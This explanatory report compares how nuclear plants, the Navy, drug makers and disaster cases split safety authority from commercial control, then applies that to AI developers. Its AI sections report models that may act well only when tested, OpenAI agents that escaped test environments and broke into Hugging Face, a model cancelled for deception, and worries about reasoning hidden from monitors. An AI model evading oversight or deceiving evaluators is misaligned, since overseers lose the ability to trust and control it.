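Suppose a nuclear plant replaces a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. One engineer designs the new pipe and another must check the design, though both may work for the same organisation. After a welder joins the pipe, someone else inspects the weld. The plans may also include a hold point, where work stops until the company's designated representative agrees to continue. If the inspection finds a serious fault, the company must find and correct the cause and report it to management. Later, auditors with no direct responsibility for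 the work check that all of this happened.

Work stops automatically at a hold point, so the inspector doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop it. If the inspector is ill or unsure, or the two sides can't agree, the pipe stays out of service. In a company where the safety officer has to object before a deadline, the same delay would let the work go ahead. An AI developer could pause a training run at set amounts of computing power until an evaluator outside the research team agreed to continue. Federal law also gives the inspector some protection by forbidding nuclear employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns.

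The International Atomic Energy Agency divides the roles in much the same way in *GSR Part 2* (2016), its standard on leadership and management for safety. Senior managers must lead on safety and remain accountable for the management system even when they delegate running it. The standard also calls for independent assessments of that system.

Rules like these don't always keep cost out of safety decisions. In 2001 the NRC asked plants with reactors at risk of cracking to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown the following spring, and the NRC agreed to a delay until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later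 concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the financial impact on the company. Davis-Besse was subject to Appendix B the whole time, but its outside regulator gave in to the cost pressure that the appendix is meant to guard against.

The NRC is now loosening some of its rules. In July 2026 it proposed a streamlined alternative to Appendix B, with requirements that vary with how important the equipment is to safety. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the alternative would also end NRC oversight of suppliers in some cases. It is unclear whether the alternative would keep the requirement for independence from cost and schedule. The proposal was apparently still pending in the autumn, when the NRC called a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations under a presidential order to speed up licensing.

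Outside review is shrinking too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC published a rule in November that limits its expert advisory committee on reactor safety to the reviews it considers legally necessary. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The NRC has also been losing experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace some of the agency's most senior people.

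### Dividing authority in the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

In April 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed and let in seawater. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if it floods. It divides authority among three groups:

- The programme manager controls the budget and schedule and has to deliver the submarine.
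- The technical authority, a group of engineers, sets the standards and decides which designs meet them.
- The safety and quality assurance office checks that the shipyard followed the standards and can prove it.

If a valve arrives late and the programme manager wants to fit a different one, the manager can do so only if the technical authority has accepted the replacement as safe, however much time it would save. The authority's engineers don't have to pay for a delay, so they have less reason to talk themselves into accepting the valve. The safety office then requires a test record or measurement that someone else can verify, not just an experienced engineer's confidence in the valve.

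An AI developer could let its chief executive decide which version of a model to sell, when and at what price, provided that a separate technical authority had accepted that version. This would address much of the worry that an independent head of safety would end up running the company, because the technical authority would have no say over which accepted version to sell.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. It has lost one since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Luck can't explain a change that large, but better designs and training must have contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the division of authority. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators used SUBSAFE as one of their models when they recommended an independent technical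 authority for NASA.

SUBSAFE still depends on honest evidence. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a Washington state foundry that supplied steel castings for Navy submarines, falsified strength test results for decades and pleaded guilty in 2021. The Navy's checkers had the records they asked for, but some of the numbers were false. An AI developer's evaluators would have the same problem if they reviewed only the research teams' own test reports.

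### Who can release a batch of medicine

In the EU, a drug maker must always have available at least one Qualified Person, a professional with a relevant degree and practical experience. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC*, the company can't sell a batch until the Qualified Person certifies that it complies with the law and with the specification that regulators approved. Regulators can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties, so signing whatever the company wants carries a personal risk.

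A chief executive who dismissed a Qualified Person for rejecting a batch still could not sell it. The company would first have to find another Qualified Person willing to certify the batch, and that person would probably ask why the last one had left. By contrast, if an AI developer's chief executive dismisses a head of safety who only gives advice, the release can usually go ahead.

In the United States, *21 CFR 211.22* requires every drug maker to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished medicines. The unit reviews production records to make sure that any errors were fully investigated. The US rule gives this authority to a department, while the European system makes one named professional personally responsible for each batch.

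Both systems allow the roles to be combined in some cases. The EU directive lets the holder of a manufacturing licence serve as the Qualified Person if the holder personally has the qualifications. The holder is usually a company, so this exception mainly matters when an individual owns the business. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows one person to handle both production and quality in very limited circumstances, but recommends that another qualified person who isn't involved in production review the quality work periodically.

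Regulators decide from clinical trials whether a medicine's benefits justify its side effects, before routine sales begin. The Qualified Person or quality unit then only has to establish that the factory made each batch of the approved product correctly. At an AI developer, the head of safety has to do both jobs, because no regulator has approved the model first.

Medicine's closest equivalent to a head of safety may be the data monitoring committee. In many large clinical trials, this group of outside experts reviews the results while the trial is still running and can recommend stopping it if patients are being harmed. The company usually doesn't see the results for each treatment until the trial ends, so its hopes for the drug are less likely to influence how people interpret the data. But the company makes the final decision on whether to follow the committee's recommendations.

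### How the arrangements compare

| | Who owns the risk | Who can stop work | What protects that person | Who inspects from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | The accountable executive | The captain or the dispatcher, for one flight | A legal right to refuse, and a law against retaliation | The FAA |
| US nuclear plants | The company that holds the licence | The company's representative, at a hold point | The rule on independence from cost and schedule, and a law against retaliation | The NRC |
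| US Navy submarines | The programme manager | The technical authority, or the safety office by withholding certification | A separate chain of command | Mostly other parts of the Navy |
| EU medicines | The holder of the manufacturing licence | The Qualified Person, for one batch | The company can't sell without a certificate | National medicines regulators |
| US medicines | The manufacturer's management | The quality control unit | Legal authority to reject, but little job security | The Food and Drug Administration |

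In every row, someone in charge remains responsible for safety even though another person can say no. A developer could therefore have both a chief executive who is responsible for safety and an independent head of safety.

The people in the table with stop authority mostly make small decisions, such as whether to stop one flight, one weld or one batch. Refusing costs the company some money but rarely threatens its future, which makes it easier to refuse. A head of safety who blocks an AI developer's main model might delay most of the company's expected revenue for months, so they would need stronger protection than a Qualified Person has. Splitting the decision into smaller ones would also help, for example by releasing a model to 1,000 customers first and requiring separate approval before wider release.

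### Running an AI developer like a nuclear plant

David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called on AI developers in October 2026 to learn from nuclear plants' layers of backup and slow, careful planning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he thought a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

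Robinson is right that other industries know how to organise this work. A developer could introduce hold points, separate inspectors and a technical authority without a scientific breakthrough. But nuclear inspection also depends on acceptance criteria, which Appendix B requires procedures to include. If the limit for a crack in a weld is 2 millimetres and the inspector measures 3, the weld fails. AI developers have no agreed standard for a safe model. If a head of safety rejects a model because its filters seem too weak, the chief executive can reasonably ask how strong they have to be. The developer can reduce this problem by writing down its criteria before it sees the test results, though it may still choose the wrong ones.

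AI developers also have very few accidents to learn from. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a severe accident, a developer would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 releases without one. It would therefore need about 300 releases without a severe accident to be reasonably confident that the risk was below 1%. An airline with 1,000 flights a day completes 300 flights in about seven hours, but a developer with one release every six weeks would need almost 35 years to reach 300, and its models would have changed completely by then.

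Faster releases make checking harder, and so do differences between one release and the next. Drug makers can release many batches a year because each batch is supposed to be the same as the last. A new AI model is more like a new drug or a new type of aircraft, which regulators take months or years to approve. Developers release new models at a pace closer to that of drug batches, although each model may have abilities that nobody has tested.

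Unlike a weld, an AI model may also be able to detect an inspection. Robinson warned that the latest models may recognise a safety test, behave well to get a good score and then act differently in real use. An independent evaluator with full authority to stop a model could still approve a dangerous one if the test result was wrong. AI developers therefore need different kinds of tests as well as different people to run them.

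## What happened where one person controlled both business and safety?

The closest documented case is OceanGate, a small US company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, had the final say over the design, operation and safety of its submersible, the Titan. It imploded in June 2023, killing him and four others. Two older cases are less direct. In 1986 an engineering executive at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, withdrew his objection to launching Challenger after his boss told him to think like a manager. Alcoa became much safer under a chief executive who put workers' safety first, but many other people also checked safety there.

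### OceanGate and the Titan

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate's safety manual described the job of director of safety, but investigators couldn't identify anyone who held it, and several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default. His formal posts were chief executive, secretary of the board and chief pilot, and he was also a co-founder and the main investor. Mission directors could cancel a dive on safety grounds, but they reported to Rush, who often overruled them. On the five-step scale, OceanGate was at step 1 in practice, though not on paper.

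David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was responsible for the safety of crew and clients. In January 2018 the company's engineers were about to hand over the first Titan, whose carbon fibre hull was unusual for a deep-sea vessel that carries people. Lochridge inspected it and reported 26 items that needed attention before anyone used it in trials. The next day, in a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded, he argued for more testing of the hull. Rush replied that "there has to be some confidence in senior management", according to the transcript quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, citing in its letter an impasse between him and Rush over the hull.

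Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, that OceanGate had punished him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him, partly for sharing confidential information with the agency. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never started on the case. He emailed the US Coast Guard to alert it, but the message didn't reach the officer he had sent it to. Lochridge withdrew his complaint that December because of the strain of the legal fight. The Coast Guard now regards the episode as a missed chance for the government to intervene early.

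The next objection had more effect. In spring 2019 Rush asked his director of engineering to approve that summer's Titanic expedition. The director thought the hull was flexing too much and refused, so Rush had to schedule more test dives. In May a pilot inspecting the submersible found a crack about four feet long. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate used the cracked hull for at least one more crewed dive before laboratory test results led the company to retire it. By then Rush had fired the director of engineering, who told investigators that two board members had wanted someone to take responsibility and that Rush had made clear he would not.

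That refusal may well have saved lives, because it delayed the expedition until the crack was found. It worked because Rush wanted the director's approval. But the director had no protection afterwards, and any successor would have known what had happened to him.

The second hull went into service in 2021. On a dive to the Titanic that July, the motors that release weights so the submersible can rise failed at about 3,800 metres. The mission director repeatedly gave instructions to drop the whole weight tray. Rush refused because OceanGate had no spare and losing the tray could disrupt later expeditions. He proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until the emergency weights came loose by themselves. The crew eventually released weights without losing the tray. A separate head of safety would not have been responsible for the cost of a new tray.

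In July 2022, people aboard the Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced. OceanGate didn't inspect the hull thoroughly, and four days later the gauges that measured how the hull deformed under pressure gave unusual readings. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's 2026 *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* describes those readings as a possible sign of structural damage, while the Coast Guard is more certain that they showed a significant failure. OceanGate had the data but kept using the hull, and by 2023 it had no director of engineering to interpret the readings.

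On June 18, 2023, the Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres with Rush at the controls. His own life depended on the hull, which gave him a stronger reason to be careful than any fine or dismissal could give a chief executive. This counts against the argument that one person who can't pass the blame will make safer decisions. Rush seems to have believed in his design, and he had removed the people best placed to tell him he was wrong.

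OceanGate's board did little to correct Rush. It had six members at the time of the accident, and he controlled most of the information they received. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, told investigators that he couldn't recall any member ever objecting at a meeting and that Rush would always be a hero to him.

The Coast Guard listed eight primary causes of the accident. Most concerned the hull's design, testing and upkeep, but one was that OceanGate used firings and the threat of firing to deter staff from raising safety concerns. The Coast Guard also concluded that appointing a director of safety could have made accidents significantly less likely. That seems doubtful if the director had reported to Rush, because Lochridge already had much of that job and lost it within a week of objecting.

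The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says more specifically that such a person needs direct access to top management and the resources to get problems fixed. That might not have been enough at OceanGate, where Rush was top management. The Canadian investigators also stress outside oversight, and the Titan had none. OceanGate hadn't registered it in any country or had it certified by a classification society, a body that checks ships against technical standards. The investigators note that a dominant leader can offset the danger of concentrated power by listening to experts, and they don't claim that such power always makes a small company unsafe.

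### The Challenger launch decision

At Morton Thiokol, different executives ran engineering and the business. Robert Lund was vice-president of engineering, Joe Kilminster ran the booster programme, and Jerry Mason was the general manager above them. On the evening of January 27, 1986, they held a teleconference with NASA about the next morning's launch. The forecast was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. Lund recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

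Testimony in the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, shows that NASA's managers challenged the engineers' data, but that one of them, George Hardy, said he wouldn't recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes to discuss the matter privately.

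The break lasted about half an hour. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned Lund about the seals in a memo the previous summer, kept arguing against the launch until he felt it was useless to continue. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalled that the managers gave him and a colleague cold stares. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

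Nothing about the rocket or the weather had changed during the break. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, against the views of its engineers. Lund was neither chief executive nor head of safety, so he didn't hold both roles, but the case shows how little the holder of a separate engineering post can achieve when he is also on the management team and his boss asks him to act like a manager.

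Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had shifted. He told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he was trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and he couldn't. If a head of safety at an AI developer had to prove that a model would cause harm before delaying it, they would usually fail too. At a nuclear plant's hold point, by contrast, work stays stopped while there is uncertainty.

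NASA did have some reason to doubt the engineers. Its officials said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains, seemed to undermine the link with cold. But the teleconference had compared only the flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was much clearer:

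| Temperature of the booster joint | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300 (35 in 10,626). Someone assigned to check the engineers' argument might have spotted the missing flights, but nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission's report covers the safety staff in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program".

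The Rogers Commission found that the people at NASA who made the final decision didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. It concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who led the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that the reporting chain didn't require him to pass the concerns on. US bank regulators require a risk department to report serious disagreements to the board, a rule that would close this kind of gap.

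### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

Paul O'Neill ran Alcoa from 1987 to 1999 and made worker safety his signature issue, with a target of zero injuries. The company's lost-workday rate, which counts injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, fell from 1.86 to 0.23 per 100 workers during his tenure, according to EHS Today (2013). The rate kept falling after he left, to 0.14 in February 2001, according to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001).

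These are the company's own figures, and a company can lower its lost-workday rate by giving injured workers light duties. Alcoa's rate was also low to begin with, at little more than a third of the 1987 US average, which O'Neill put at 5.0 (*'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2013).

The national rate of all reported injuries and illnesses, a broader measure, also fell, by 31%, from 8.9 per 100 workers in 1992 (*Occupational Injury and Illness Rates*, 1998) to 6.1 in 2000 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Rate of on-the-job injuries and illnesses at record low*, 2001). The national trend therefore probably accounts for some of Alcoa's improvement but not most of it.

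O'Neill's position did help. When Alcoa's lawyers worried that displaying the names of injured employees would invite lawsuits, he offered to pay any damages himself. A safety manager could hardly have made that offer or overruled the lawyers. O'Neill could also punish senior people who hid problems. In 1996 workers from an Alcoa plant in Ciudad Acuña, Mexico, and a nun who supported them complained at the shareholders' meeting that fumes had made employees ill. O'Neill investigated and dismissed the executive in charge of the business for failing to report what had happened.

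That episode also shows the limits of a chief executive's good intentions. O'Neill had demanded prompt reports of injuries for nine years, yet he had to learn about this case from outsiders. OSHA had no authority over that plant. O'Neill was unusually committed to safety, but he was never the only judge of whether Alcoa was safe. At its US plants, OSHA could inspect and impose fines, unions could take up complaints, and state laws required compensation for injured workers.

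### Four differences between the cases

| | OceanGate | Morton Thiokol | Alcoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly errors showed | Warnings over several years, then one fatal failure | Seal damage on earlier flights, then disaster the next morning | Usually within days, as injuries |
| Who could object | Senior staff, but the decision was Rush's | Engineers, but the decision was their managers' | Workers, unions and safety staff |
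| Were objectors protected? | By law, but not in practice | Only after Congress took an interest | Partly, by law, unions and O'Neill's support |
| Could an outside body stop the work? | None that was checking the Titan | NASA, which was also the customer | OSHA, through the courts, at US plants |

The first row probably explains most of the difference between Alcoa and OceanGate. At Alcoa's 1987 injury rate, a company with 50,000 workers would have about 930 lost-workday injuries a year. A 10% change from one year to the next would be roughly twice what chance alone usually produces, so the chief executive would soon know whether a new precaution was working. The Titan's second hull had made 14 dives to the seabed near the Titanic before its last one. Even if each of those dives had carried a 10% risk of killing everyone aboard, the hull would have had a 23% chance of surviving all 14.

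AI developers face both frequent, measurable harms and rare, catastrophic ones. A chatbot that often gives bad medical advice will produce complaints and countable errors, and a chief executive who cared about them could probably reduce them much as O'Neill reduced injuries at Alcoa. A model that might help someone carry out one devastating attack gives no such feedback. Alcoa's record is therefore weak evidence that a chief executive can safely judge the most serious risks alone.

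People objected before both disasters, and the companies punished some of them. Allan McDonald, who managed the booster project for Thiokol, had refused to sign the launch recommendation, so Kilminster signed it. After McDonald testified to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol took away his responsibilities. It restored them under pressure from Congress, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint. That protection may have been fair to McDonald, but it came too late to help prevent the accident. Lochridge had no such backing, and MF Global's risk officer also lost his job after objecting.

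NASA's power to stop the launch was also less useful than it seemed, because NASA wanted to launch and its managers pushed back hard when the supplier urged delay. An outside body with a stake in going ahead can share the company's bias.

### What three cases can't establish

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from three chosen cases. OceanGate and Challenger are famous because people died, and Alcoa because it did well. The Titan's story would read the same whether one or 100 out of 1,000 companies run like OceanGate had killed their customers. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, and investigators rarely write long reports about engineers who predicted disasters that never happened.

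Organisations that separate business from safety have had disasters too. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused automatic software to push their noses down. Boeing was a large company with specialist safety engineers. The FAA had to approve the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unmodified aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet it let airlines keep flying them while Boeing worked on a fix.

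## What happened when safety and commercial aims clashed at AI developers?

In most of the clashes that have become public, the company's executives have ended up in control. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days, and several safety researchers who objected from inside the company later resigned or lost their jobs. But in 2026 OpenAI's management paused its most advanced work and shelved a model it had planned to sell. Executives do sometimes give up revenue for safety, then, though it is much less clear whether anyone could have forced them to.

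### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. The directors said he had not been candid with them and had made it harder for them to do their jobs, as Điệp Anh reported in *'Ba nhà nghiên cứu hàng đầu OpenAI đồng loạt từ chức'*. Legally, nobody could overrule them. A nonprofit board controlled the for-profit business that Altman led, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no direct say in how the company was governed, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

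The directors could replace the chief executive, but they couldn't make staff stay. On the day of the dismissal, The Information reported that three senior researchers were leaving. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led the team that assessed the potential dangers of OpenAI's models. The board had already stopped trusting what its chief executive told it, and it was now about to lose one of the people best placed to inform it about the models.

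Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. About 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees, so only about 40 would have remained if everyone who signed had left. Staff also had money at stake because OpenAI was planning a sale that would let them cash in some of their shares. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

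The board made its position worse by giving no examples of what Altman had done. Staff couldn't check the accusation before deciding whether to side with a chief executive they knew. The details came out later and only through the press. Altman had reportedly misled one director into believing that a second wanted a third removed, and Sutskever had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives.

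When Altman returned, most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, gained a non-voting observer at board meetings. Altman became a director again in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the reviewers information.

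People still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was about safety. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to remove Altman, responded with a statement that stressed deception and manipulation. Both accounts are compatible with a dispute about oversight, since directors can't judge whether a company is being careful if they can't rely on what its chief executive tells them. But the board wasn't trying to stop a particular model, so the episode is better evidence of who controls OpenAI than of how it weighs risks.

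### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team, May 2024

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, even though OpenAI had promised it 20%. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time. OpenAI then closed the team and said it would integrate its members more deeply into the company's other research.

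Leike had a senior title, and OpenAI had publicly promised computing power for his team's work, but other executives allocated it. If they gave his team less than it expected, he could complain or leave. The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total.

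Many of OpenAI's safety specialists left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had himself resigned, estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of highly capable future AI and that about 16 remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He described those who left as people "individually giving up", not as an organised protest. The estimate comes from a critic of the company, though he said he had given up his OpenAI shares to be free to speak. OpenAI could reasonably argue that safety researchers do more good when they work alongside the people who build models, and its chief research officer made much the same case for the merger in 2026.

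The Safety and Security Committee played no part in either of these episodes, because OpenAI's board created it only after Leike had gone.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. The pledge made stopping the default, as a hold point does at a nuclear plant. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would now consider delaying a dangerous model mainly if it had a significant lead over competitors.

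Jared Kaplan, who was both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer, defended the change, telling Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors carried on. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk in place of the automatic stop.

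Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read an early draft. He thought the change was understandable but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument has another weakness. If four developers each decide that pausing would only help the other three, none of them will pause, although all four might prefer that everyone did. The argument is a good reason to seek a joint agreement, and that September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did propose slowing the most advanced AI development. But a developer that has already said it won't stop alone has less to offer in such an agreement. A company that cared only about revenue would also say that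 its competitors would go ahead anyway.

With Kaplan in both jobs, Anthropic had no separate safety officer whose opinion of the change could have helped outsiders judge it. The board was supposed to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but if the trustees objected, they didn't do so publicly. It would still be unfair to infer from Kaplan's two jobs that he argued in bad faith, since someone with no shares in Anthropic could hold the same view, and Painter partly did.

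### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, June 2026

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026. He alleges that xAI illegally fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, he says he repeatedly complained that the company's neglect of safety in its chatbot, Grok, virtually guaranteed that it would break the law. He mentions possible violations ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

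Kim doesn't directly blame Musk, who he says expected proper safety tests. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and dismissed Kim just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. If this is true, the chief executive's support for safety did little good because Ba disagreed and controlled Kim's job. A separate safety department with direct access to Musk might have let Kim give his presentation anyway.

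These are one side's claims. Kim is seeking damages, and he filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. He now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Employers in such cases often say the employee performed badly or the job had changed, and a court would have to compare that explanation with emails and performance reviews.

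### OpenAI pauses and shelves a model, July to September 2026

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company also failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

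This is the clearest known case of an AI developer putting a launch date ahead of a safety warning, and Altman may have had little to do with it. Employees told the newspaper that he wasn't closely involved in security and that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions. Brockman also has commercial responsibilities, so someone below the chief executive can also be responsible for both commercial and safety decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to improve its security faster.

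Better monitoring would probably have helped. When OpenAI later ran its new monitors on the records of the attack, they raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The test somewhat overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI built them after it knew what the attack looked like.

After the attack, OpenAI's management accepted delays in developing its models. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after further incidents, it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI claims that this pause hurt its competitive position, which is plausible because the company couldn't know whether its rivals would stop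 too.

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, and had been more deceptive (Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). The next day, OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its annual developer conference. It planned to charge a fifth of Astra's price for Sol (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*), so it still had a new model to sell but gave up a more expensive one.

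These decisions suggest that a merged safety and research department will not always favour a release. Jain worked under Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of both, and the bad test results still reached people who acted on them. But Astra also often ignored instructions, which would have annoyed customers, so cancelling it was partly ordinary quality control. A harder test would be a model that works perfectly for customers and is dangerous only to other people.

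The pauses are better evidence of a willingness to put safety first, since OpenAI stopped work that no customer had complained about. But the company was under heavy outside pressure. Its agents had attacked other organisations, it faced questions from regulators and members of Congress, and another break-in could have harmed it much more than losing a few weeks of training.

The Safety and Security Committee's role in the pauses is hard to establish. OpenAI describes it only in general terms, saying that decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The directors could have demanded the pauses, approved them or only heard about them. Christiano, who was unusually worried about AI risk, joined the committee on September 9. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote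 that rapid AI progress might lead to a catastrophic loss of control very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to make that risk acceptable. The broader pause came about two weeks after he joined, but the September incidents could explain it just as well as his arrival.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, three days after OpenAI cancelled Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

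The researchers had also been arguing about how future models should work. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and people or other software can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. The researchers worried about new designs that might make models more capable but let them write down less of their reasoning. A developer that avoided such designs might fall behind one that didn't, so safety and competition directly conflicted. Balesni circulated a proposal for companies to agree not to use these designs and discussed it with a director and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of the Journal's reporting.

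On September 1 The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's latest model used a technique of this kind. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on the METR investigation. About a week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. The three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything.

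| | Reason the researcher was given, by their own account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to talk to them and removed company secrets first |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

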